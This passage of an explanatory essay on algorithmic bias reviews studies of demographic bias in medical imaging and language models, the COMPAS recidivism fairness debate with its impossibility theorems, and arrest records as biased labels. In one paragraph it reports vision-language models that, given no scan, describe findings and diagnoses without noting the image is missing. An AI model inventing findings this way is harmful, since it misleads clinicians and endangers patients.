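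Developers therefore can't stop an image model from inferring race by withholding the patient's race, just as the company with 2,000 applicants couldn't hide sex by deleting a column. They would have to remove the signal from the image itself, and nobody knows where it is. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

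### Knowing a patient's group and using it

Gichoya and colleagues say that their work established no new gap in performance. Elsewhere they suggest that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different races, which goes further than their experiments showed. A network that can learn to predict race when trained to do so may not use race when trained to find pneumonia.

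*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, a 2026 study, tested whether hidden information about race affected a model that reads written pathology reports, which describe a patient's tissue, and predicts where the cancer is. Few of the features that helped the model find the cancer site also helped to predict race. When the researchers removed these shared features, a combined measure of accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points for White, Black and Asian patients. Results varied more for smaller groups. Hidden information about race seems to have had little effect on this model.

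Models that read microscope slides may behave differently from models that read text reports. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* warns that the slides often come from large academic hospitals, whose patients may not resemble those of a community clinic. This is a reason to test such models on more varied patients, but it doesn't show whether the models are less accurate for some groups.

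*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, a 2025 study of photoacoustic tomography (imaging that combines light and sound), trained classifiers on datasets that deliberately varied how common disease was in men and women. Disease was equally common in both sexes in one dataset. In the others, it was twice as common in men, five times as common in men, or present only in men. A classifier trained on the last dataset can do well in training by recognising men. The researchers concluded that such shortcuts lead to sex bias, although the test pool held only 40 cases.

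This fault can make a model work less well for women even when the data include many of them, because too few of those women are ill. In Larrazabal's experiment, by contrast, women were missing from the data, and each sex had equal numbers of ill patients.

### Models that learn from reports

Newer systems for reading X-rays often learn from pairs of images and written reports, without anyone labelling the diseases. To check for pneumonia with one of these vision-language models, a researcher compares the image with two sentences, one saying the patient has pneumonia and one saying the patient does not, and takes the closer match. Training without labels avoids some labelling errors in principle, but the reports still leave out whatever the radiologists who wrote them tended to overlook.

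In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 Stanford images, it matched or beat radiologists at detecting three conditions, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did, most of all between White men and Black women.

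This study is more informative than a test of the model alone because it compares the model with radiologists, and radiologists' annotations of the images are better labels than software can extract from reports. However, the researchers used one cut-off for everyone, so the objection about base rates applies here too. Only about 5% of patients in the full Stanford collection are Black, so the comparison by race probably rests on few people. The article's p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, are far too small for 666 images and probably come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same data. Because radiologists also supplied the correct answers, the test can't reveal mistakes that radiologists in general make.

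The Spanish data allowed a broader test, with 48 kinds of finding. For 31 of them, the rate of missed findings differed by more than five percentage points between men and women. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, but only 102 images showed that finding.

Yang and colleagues also asked three radiologists to guess patients' age, sex and race from 480 X-rays. The radiologists did barely better than chance on race. A simple classifier that used CheXzero's internal representation of the same images identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information might drive the gaps in diagnosis, but they did not show this. Learning from reports had no consistent effect on fairness, since CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional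 model on the Boston data but generally larger ones elsewhere.

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) controlled for base rates by drawing 6,048 yes-or-no questions from ChestX-ray14 so that each combination of sex, age band, finding and correct answer appeared 72 times. They tested five small open models and, after correcting for the number of tests, found no gap by sex or age. They could have reliably detected a difference of about five percentage points. The data set does not record race, so they could not test for a racial gap.

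This is some evidence that matching the cases removes part of the gap that earlier studies measured. But three of the five models scored between 50% and 53% overall on questions where guessing gives 50%, and a model that can't do the task is unlikely to do it better for one group. Two of the three, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" for all 432 patients with a collapsed lung, a condition that can kill within hours, so their miss rate was the same for men and women. Their explanations fluently described the signs of a collapsed lung but stated that the image didn't show them. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters found only 19 of the 432.

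### When only the description changes

The problem is easier to test for in language models, because a researcher can change the description of the patient without changing the symptoms. This is the same method as the paired résumé audit, applied to case histories.

Omar and colleagues published the largest test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic details, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They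 also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The differences remained after correction for multiple testing, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines explained them.

Most of these patients would have received more care, whereas the cost algorithm gave Black patients less. More care is not always better, because invasive procedures carry risks and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can distract from the illness that brought someone to hospital. The income result is closer to the familiar pattern, in which expensive tests go to people who can pay.

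Three Chinese models tested in 2025 also gave different advice depending on the patient's background. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that one of them, Qwen, recommended transfer to another hospital more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication.

Diagnosis itself may be less sensitive to these details. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) made eight versions of each of 286 published cases from the journal *Radiology*, one for every combination of four races or ethnicities and two sexes. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written descriptions of the scans and with the scans themselves, and concluded that the models showed racial and sex biases.

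The results do not support that conclusion. The researchers made 216 comparisons between races and counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Without any bias, they would expect about 11 significant results (0.05 × 216 = 10.8), and they found 10. They also made 72 comparisons between sexes, where they would expect between three and four significant results by chance, and found four. They did not correct for the number of comparisons because they considered the study exploratory. Accuracy also varied little. With written descriptions, GPT-5 was right between 80.5% and 82.3% of the time for every group and form of instruction.

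The journal published these cases between 1998 and 2024, so some may also have been in the models' training data, and a model that had memorized a diagnosis could give it without using the patient's race. Still, the contrast with Omar's results makes sense, because a published radiology puzzle has one correct diagnosis, while the decision to order a scan or refer a patient leaves room for judgment. Similarly, Castleman and colleagues found that demographic preferences in hiring appeared mostly between equally qualified candidates.

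If a patient's stated demographics influence a diagnosis because the evidence leaves room for judgment, they should have the most influence when the model has no evidence. *Hearsay* (2026) tested vision-language models in this situation, which can arise when a hospital's software fails to attach a scan. The models often described findings and gave diagnoses without pointing out that the image was missing. These findings and diagnoses varied with the patient's stated demographics, in directions consistent with the biases that other studies had found when images were present.

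Most of these results describe outdated models. Newer versions have replaced all three models that Horiuchi and colleagues tested, and the nine in Omar's study are older still. A 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, includes a finding that GPT-3.5-turbo, now retired, predicted death for 56.54% of White patients and up to 62.25% of Black patients. The hiring audits showed that a bias can reverse direction between models, so none of these figures should replace a test of the model a hospital plans to use.

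### From test sets to patients

None of these studies followed patients whose care depended on the model. Obermeyer and colleagues could examine who had entered a real hospital's programme, while the studies of X-rays, skin photographs and case histories tested models on stored cases. Those tests show what a model would get wrong if a clinic used it in the same way on similar people, but not whether anyone's cancer or collapsed lung went untreated because of it.

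A diagnosis that a model misses in a test might not be missed in a clinic, where a radiologist who reads every X-ray may catch the mistake. But people often follow biased advice, as they did in the hiring experiments. When a model is used for triage, its output can determine how long a patient waits for the radiologist, so the patient may be harmed before anyone can correct the mistake.

A model's effect on patients also depends on the care it replaces. Daneshjou and colleagues report that patients with darker skin already receive skin cancer diagnoses at later stages. The original DeepDerm would probably have made this worse, since it detected 23% of the cancers on dark skin, while the dermatologists detected 59% from the same photographs. After fine-tuning, the models outperformed the dermatologists on dark skin. To measure the effect on patients, a clinic would have to compare each group's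 diagnoses and outcomes with and without the model.

The comparison is hardest to make for people who have no dermatologist. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an estimate that three billion people lack adequate care for skin disease, and some of them may be able to get an opinion only from a phone app. The December 2025 meta-analysis found that skin-lesion models performed best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphones.

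## Is the COMPAS recidivism score biased against Black defendants?

American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 study by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, found that the score wrongly rated Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, as risky nearly twice as often as White defendants. The company that owns COMPAS replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims are correct and rest on the same records. Whether COMPAS is biased therefore depends partly on which kind of equality fairness requires, and partly on details of how the score was built that the company has not published.

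### What goes into the score

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its owner, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* dates the tool to the 1990s and describes the 137 questions that defendants answer after arrest. Defendants are asked whether their parents were ever in jail or prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs, but no question asks about race.

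The software turns the answers into separate scores for reoffending in general, violent reoffending and failing to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are ranks within a reference group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

Few of the 137 answers affect the prediction. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the other questions identify needs, such as treatment. The violent score has five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. Severson (2026) notes in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report on a jail in New Mexico, that the company has published the inputs but not their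 weights. Inputs like these can differ between racial groups even though race is not one of them.

Hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS before trial, at sentencing or in custody. A New Mexico jail uses it to decide how securely to house people. Broward County used it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider it at sentencing.

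### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

The journalists counted someone as reoffending if police arrested and booked them for a new crime within two years. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk" and compared the ratings of 7,214 people, most of them Black or White, with whether those people reoffended.

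| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of higher-rated people who reoffended | 62.97% | 59.13% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black and 23% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black and 48% of White defendants as low risk. Both kinds of mistake therefore favoured White defendants, at least where a higher-risk rating counts against someone.

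The gap remained when the journalists counted only high scores, not medium ones, as positive. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. The violent recidivism score had a similar gap, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants. It also predicted poorly overall, since only about one in five of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

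Longer criminal records explain some of the difference, but not all. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at people who did not reoffend. The odds of a higher-risk rating were more than 2.5 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of past offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. The gap also remained among people with few or no past offences.

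This does not show that COMPAS uses race in some hidden way, because the Broward file lacks several inputs to the company's scores, such as problems with work or education, and those could account for the rest.

### The company's defence

Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It mainly argues that the same rating should mean the same risk for everyone. A judge knows a defendant's rating but not whether they will reoffend, so the useful measure is how often people with that rating reoffend. Among those with the higher-risk rating, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants did.

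In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp compared rearrest rates at each risk level and came to a similar conclusion. The three criminal justice researchers said they were not endorsing COMPAS.

| Rating | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Black defendants had slightly higher rearrest rates at every COMPAS risk level, so if the ratings misstate the chance of rearrest because of race, they understate it for Black defendants.

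Flores and colleagues also object that Northpointe designed these scores for people on probation or parole, and never meant them as yes-or-no predictions. The first objection is more a criticism of how Broward County used the score than a defence of the score itself. Suresh and Guttag would call that use deployment bias, and it can still harm the defendants whom the county scored. The second objection has some merit, but a judge deciding on release faces a yes-or-no choice, and the gap appears at both cut-offs that the journalists tried.

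COMPAS does not always meet Northpointe's standard. Judged by what the ratings meant, the clearest bias in Broward County was against women. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A high rating therefore exaggerated the risk for women. Northpointe offers a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

### How a calibrated score produces unequal errors

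Suppose a score rates people as either high or low risk, and two groups, A and B, have 100 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend, as do 30% of those rated low risk, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that 70 people in group A are rated high risk, compared with only 30 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score, reoffend | 42 | 18 |
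| Higher score, do not reoffend | 28 | 12 |
| Lower score, reoffend | 9 | 21 |
| Lower score, do not reoffend | 21 | 49 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 28 of 49, or 57% | 12 of 61, or 20% |
| False negative rate | 9 of 51, or 18% | 21 of 39, or 54% |

The example's base rates match those of Black and White defendants in the Broward data, and its errors are even more unequal than the real ones. Yet every score is accurate, and nobody's score depends on their group. More people in group A have the higher score, and 40% of those people will not reoffend, so more of the group's members who will not reoffend are wrongly classified as high risk.

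Chouldechova gives an exact formula for this. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend.

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. These make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so the total number flagged is (1 − FNR)pN ÷ PPV. A share 1 − PPV of that total will not reoffend. Dividing the number of such people by everyone in the group who does not reoffend, (1 − p)N, gives

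FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The Broward figures fit as follows.

| Term | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| PPV | 0.630 | 0.591 |
| FNR | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| FPR, the product of the last three rows | 0.448 | 0.235 |

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates of reoffending, they can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In Broward, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the rate for White defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders, which widened the gap, while the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it.

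The formula guarantees some gap in error rates, but not this particular one. A court could choose a different gap, though every choice has a drawback. If the Black false positive rate matched the White rate of 23%, with a PPV of 59% for both groups, the Black false negative rate would have to be 68%. The score would then miss more than two-thirds of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

Alternatively, the court could equalise both error rates and accept that a higher-risk rating would mean a different chance of reoffending for each group. If Black defendants had the same error rates as White defendants, 70% of Black defendants rated higher-risk would reoffend, against 59% of White defendants with that rating. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best option, and notes that a court could do it by setting a different cut-off for each group. But some White defendants would then be rated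 higher-risk while Black defendants with the same level of risk were rated lower-risk.

### The general theorem

Chouldechova's formula concerns a score with a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- Within each group, a score of 0.6 means that 60% of the people with it reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
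- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No method of scoring can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the average score of a group's members who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. The first condition makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so

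(1 − p)x + py = p

and therefore

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, then p/(1 − p) must equal x/(1 − y) in both, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1, because both sides of p(1 − y) = x(1 − p) are then zero whatever p is.

If the groups have equal base rates, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions. That score would be useless to a judge, but more informative ones may exist. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost equal base rates.

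Neither exception comes close to applying in Broward. The base rates were 51% and 39%, and the COMPAS risk categories put pairs of defendants in the right order only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The theorem holds regardless of where the scores come from, so it applies to judges as much as to software. Replacing COMPAS with human judgment would not remove the conflict, and it would make the errors harder to count.

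### Which equality should a court want?

Kleinberg and colleagues give reasons for wanting each condition but do not choose between them. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of race. But people who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve higher scores than people in another group who also will not reoffend.

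Flores and colleagues regard the choice as settled, because professional standards for psychological testing define bias by what a score predicts. They attribute the difference in rearrest rates to defendants' behaviour and the justice system, and say it has no bearing on whether the test is biased. Those standards are a good way to check whether a test measures the same thing in everyone, but a court can't use them to decide how to share out the harm from mistakes, which is the question the false positive rates raise.

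Chouldechova calculates that harm for a hypothetical sentencing rule that gives everyone above the cut-off the longer of two sentences. If the longer sentence adds ten months, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average 10 × (0.4485 − 0.2345), or about 2.1, months more than White defendants who would not reoffend. Where a high rating brings extra help instead of punishment, the same gap favors Black defendants, and the reoffenders whom the score misses go without that help.

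The Broward file can't show how much harm the ratings actually did, because it records ratings and arrests but not why judges made their decisions. There is some evidence that the ratings influenced judges. Cowgill, who ran the hiring experiment with software engineers, used the same data to compare defendants on either side of the cutoffs between risk levels. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that Cowgill found a non-trivial effect on bail decisions, and that longer detention affected whether people reoffended. If detention makes reoffending more likely, a high rating could help cause the outcome it predicts, and the score would look better calibrated than it should.

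Calibration also doesn't rule out bias if the label is a poor proxy for the outcome of interest. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated for cost but badly biased as a measure of illness. COMPAS is roughly calibrated for rearrest, which may differ from reoffending if police catch offenders in one group more often than in another.

On the published evidence, COMPAS did not overstate Black defendants' chances of rearrest, so the strongest claim of bias fails. A narrower claim holds, because among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have received a rating that could keep them in jail. The formula explains why this inequality arises but does not justify it.

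### An error in the Broward file

The journalists published their data, which became perhaps the most widely used data set in research on algorithmic fairness. In 2019 Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, found that the journalists had made a mistake in choosing whom to include in it.

ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The journalists dropped people assessed later who had not reoffended, but kept those who reoffended within two years, even if they were assessed as late as December 2014. This error left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

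| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

ProPublica's central finding holds despite its mistake. The false positive rates did not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the error did not affect those people. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had much the same mix of ratings as the others.

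The company's defence also still holds, though slightly less well. The gap in PPV grows from about four percentage points to about six, so a higher-risk rating is a little further from meaning the same thing in both groups. It still errs towards understating the risk for Black defendants. But the rating is less informative for both groups than the original figures implied. About half of the White defendants rated higher-risk, and 45% of the Black ones, were not arrested again within two years.

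Northpointe had used the faulty file in its reply without noticing the problem, as had Flores and colleagues in theirs, so the rearrest rates in both replies are also too high. People judged COMPAS with badly curated data, but that is not evidence that the data Northpointe used to build it was badly curated too. Barenstein considers it unlikely that the company made the same mistake.

### Do 137 questions beat a stranger's guess?

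The usual justification for accepting COMPAS's unequal errors is its accuracy. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) challenged this by comparing COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each of them 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, listing sex, age, current charge and past offences. Their predictions of reoffending were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

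The volunteers' predictions were also about as unequal by race as the software's, even though the descriptions left out race. Given the theorem, we would expect this from anyone who predicts rearrest from age and criminal record.

Dressel and Farid then built a simple model that was nearly as accurate as COMPAS using only age and number of past convictions. In reply, equivant said that they had wrongly described COMPAS as having 137 inputs when it has six, and that they had probably tested their model on the same data used to build it, which would overstate its accuracy. The first correction is fair and makes the comparison less surprising, but it doesn't make COMPAS more accurate. The second objection matters less than it would for a complicated model, because a rule with two inputs can memorise little about thousands of defendants.

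The company also took the result to confirm that COMPAS meets an accepted standard of accuracy, an AUC of 0.70. ProPublica had found 0.66 on a closely related measure.

In another reply, *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued that the experiment gave the volunteers two advantages that judges lack. The volunteers saw only facts relevant to the prediction, while real case files are full of irrelevant detail. They learned after each answer whether they had been right, but judges seldom find out what happened to the people they release. Holsinger and colleagues also pointed out that COMPAS's small lead was statistically significant.

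Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new volunteers. The researchers repeated the original task and got nearly the same result. Volunteers who received feedback were right 64% of the time and those without it 62%, so feedback explains little of the original finding.

Feedback mattered much more when the outcome was rare. In one data set, only 11% of defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right about 89% of the defendants, volunteers with feedback about 83%, and volunteers without it about 60%. The volunteers without feedback kept overestimating the danger even after learning the base rate. A rule that predicts no violence from anyone would also be right 89% of the time, so this result is stronger evidence that people overestimate danger than that COMPAS predicts violence well.

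The better evidence for risk tools comes from a test of how well they rank offenders by risk. Lin and colleagues gave volunteers fuller descriptions of offenders, including education, work and drug use, and compared their rankings with those of a questionnaire other than COMPAS, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised. In one state, the half of offenders whom the volunteers ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who returned to custody, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the questionnaire and 80% for a statistical model the researchers built.

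Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. But the two sets of findings are compatible, because people can predict nearly as well as a formula when they have a few strong clues, and the formula does better when both have more information. All the volunteers were members of the public, so neither study compared COMPAS with judges. For Broward, the small model's performance suggests that most of the score's predictive power comes from age and criminal record, which a court could weigh openly.

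### What nobody outside the company can check

The data Northpointe used to build COMPAS are not public, so outsiders don't know who was in them, how many were Black, which places they came from or how well those places resemble Broward County. Outsiders also can't see the weights, although Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to work out the calculation from public records in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. The outcome is better documented, since a 2009 Northpointe study defined reoffending as a new arrest that led to a charge.

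The gap in error rates between Black and white defendants isn't enough to establish whether the data biased the score. If Black defendants in one county committed more new crimes, perhaps because of poverty, a calibrated score would have a higher false positive rate for them even if the developer's records were flawless. In a second county, both groups might offend equally often but police might arrest Black offenders more. A score trained on those arrests could also be calibrated for rearrest and have the same gap. The counts of ratings and rearrests could be identical in both counties, but the data would have biased the score only in the second.

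Obermeyer and colleagues could check how well the cost of care reflected hospital patients' health because they also had blood tests and diagnoses. The Broward County data has no independent measure of crime to compare with arrests.

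## What do arrest records measure, and whom do risk tools fit?

An arrest record shows that police suspected someone of a crime and caught them. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and some arrests are mistakes. Developers train recidivism tools on arrests or convictions anyway, because nobody has a list of who reoffended. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that designers choose an outcome to estimate what they would like to know, and that large enough data sets exist for only a few outcomes. Even if the records showed exactly who reoffended, a tool could fail if its developers trained it on a different population from the one it scores.

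### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, leave prison, and 400 in each group commit another crime. Half of each group is under 25, and 60% of these younger people reoffend, compared with 20% of the older ones. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A but a quarter of those in group B, perhaps because they patrol A's neighbourhoods more heavily. A developer trains a model to predict rearrest from a person's age and neighbourhood, and the neighbourhood reveals the person's group.

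| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a new crime | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 200 | 100 |
| Score of people under 25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Score of older people | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Flagged with a cut-off of 0.2 | 500 | 0 |
| False positive rate, measured by actual crime | 200 of 600, or 33% | 0% |
| False negative rate, measured by actual crime | 100 of 400, or 25% | 100% |

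If we ignore mistaken arrests, the best score for a person with features x is

P(arrest | x) = P(crime | x) × P(arrest | crime, x)

A court wants to know how likely a person is to reoffend, but a model trained on arrest records learns only the product of that probability and the probability that police arrest someone who reoffends. A young person in group A therefore gets twice the score of a young person in group B who is just as likely to reoffend, because police are twice as likely to arrest reoffenders in group A.

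An auditor with only the arrest records would see a calibrated score and base rates of 20% and 10%, but no sign that the difference comes entirely from policing.

### Which crimes lead to an arrest?

Real arrest rates can differ this much, but not always in the direction critics of risk tools expect. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for crimes that police actively look for, such as drug and traffic offences.

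Arrest records may be less biased for violent crime than for other crimes. Police have much less choice about whether to make an arrest, and the racial mix of the violent offenders whom victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix of people arrested. Some earlier studies found that police arrested Black violent offenders at lower rates than White ones. For these reasons, several recent evaluations of risk tools counted only violent arrests, which some researchers consider the least biased measure available.

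Fogliato and colleagues tested this assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
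| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate accounted for most of the 20-point gap statewide.

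Police in places like Memphis may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Police agencies may also record crimes differently, and some states require an arrest after a report of domestic violence. The FBI data can't show which explanation is right.

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for circumstances such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. The difference almost disappeared for assaults, but the odds of arrest for robbery remained about 27% higher for White offenders. But the result depended on which incidents they included. In simple assaults and rapes with Black victims, for example, White offenders appeared less likely to be arrested than Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues therefore warn against treating any single figure as the effect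 of race.

Records of arrests for violent offences show no general tendency by police to arrest Black offenders more readily, as those who defend using these records argue. If anything, a tool trained on them may underestimate the risk from Black offenders, especially in cities with low arrest rates. Concern about over-policing applies more to scores for general reoffending, such as the main COMPAS score, because these also count arrests for drug offences.

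Violent arrests are still an uneven measure of violence. Only about a quarter of reported rapes lead to an arrest, a smaller share than for aggravated assaults, so a tool would rate someone likely to commit rape as safer than someone equally likely to commit an aggravated assault. Arrest records also miss unreported crimes, and victims reported only two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, according to a national survey.

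A developer can't correct a score by dividing it by the local arrest rate, because past arrests are often among a tool's inputs and policing therefore affects the features as well as the label. Some people commit more than 100 crimes a year with a low chance of arrest for each, but the FBI data can't be used to count one person's crimes because they don't identify offenders. Fogliato and colleagues warn that adjusting a tool to look fairer on rearrest data could make it less fair in predicting actual reoffending.

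### Outcomes that detention hides

Arrest records also can't show what people in jail would have done if a judge had released them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it through bail. A released defendant may return for trial, miss it or commit another crime, but a detained defendant has no chance to do any of these. Hiring has the same problem, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

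Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 whose families come to court, and 6 of them commit a crime. If the judge had also released the other 40, 16 of those 40 would have committed one. The true risk for someone with this file is 22%, but an estimate based only on the released defendants would be 10%.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the recorded outcome as

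Y = D × Y*

where Y* is 1 if the person would offend when released, and D is 1 if the judge releases them. Every detained person has a recorded outcome of zero, whatever they would have done. A developer who mistook those zeros for good behaviour would estimate the risk at 6%. Without further assumptions, the data show only that the risk lies between 6%, if none of the 40 would have offended, and 46%, if all of them would have. The paper develops methods for narrowing such ranges.

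Judges' release decisions can bias the data in the opposite direction to heavy policing. If judges release Black defendants only when the case for release is unusually strong, the Black defendants with known outcomes will be unusually low-risk. A model may then underestimate the risk for other Black defendants. The two distortions could partly cancel out, but a developer can't tell from the arrest records whether they do.

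One way around the problem is to use differences between judges. Courts often assign cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one 70%. Researchers can take the people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and let an algorithm "detain" the riskiest until only 70% of the original group remain free. They then compare the reoffending rate among those people with the rate among the people the strict judge released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that studies using this method found that algorithms could outperform some judges. But the method provides no information about the 10% whom even the lenient judge detained.

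Another approach is to give more weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the judge knew. If judges detain everyone of a certain type, there are no released defendants of that type to weight. The researchers propose using the experts' decisions to fill in the missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts agree because the danger is obvious, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, that prejudice becomes a label, as happened with the selectors at St George's.

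### Ewert v. Canada

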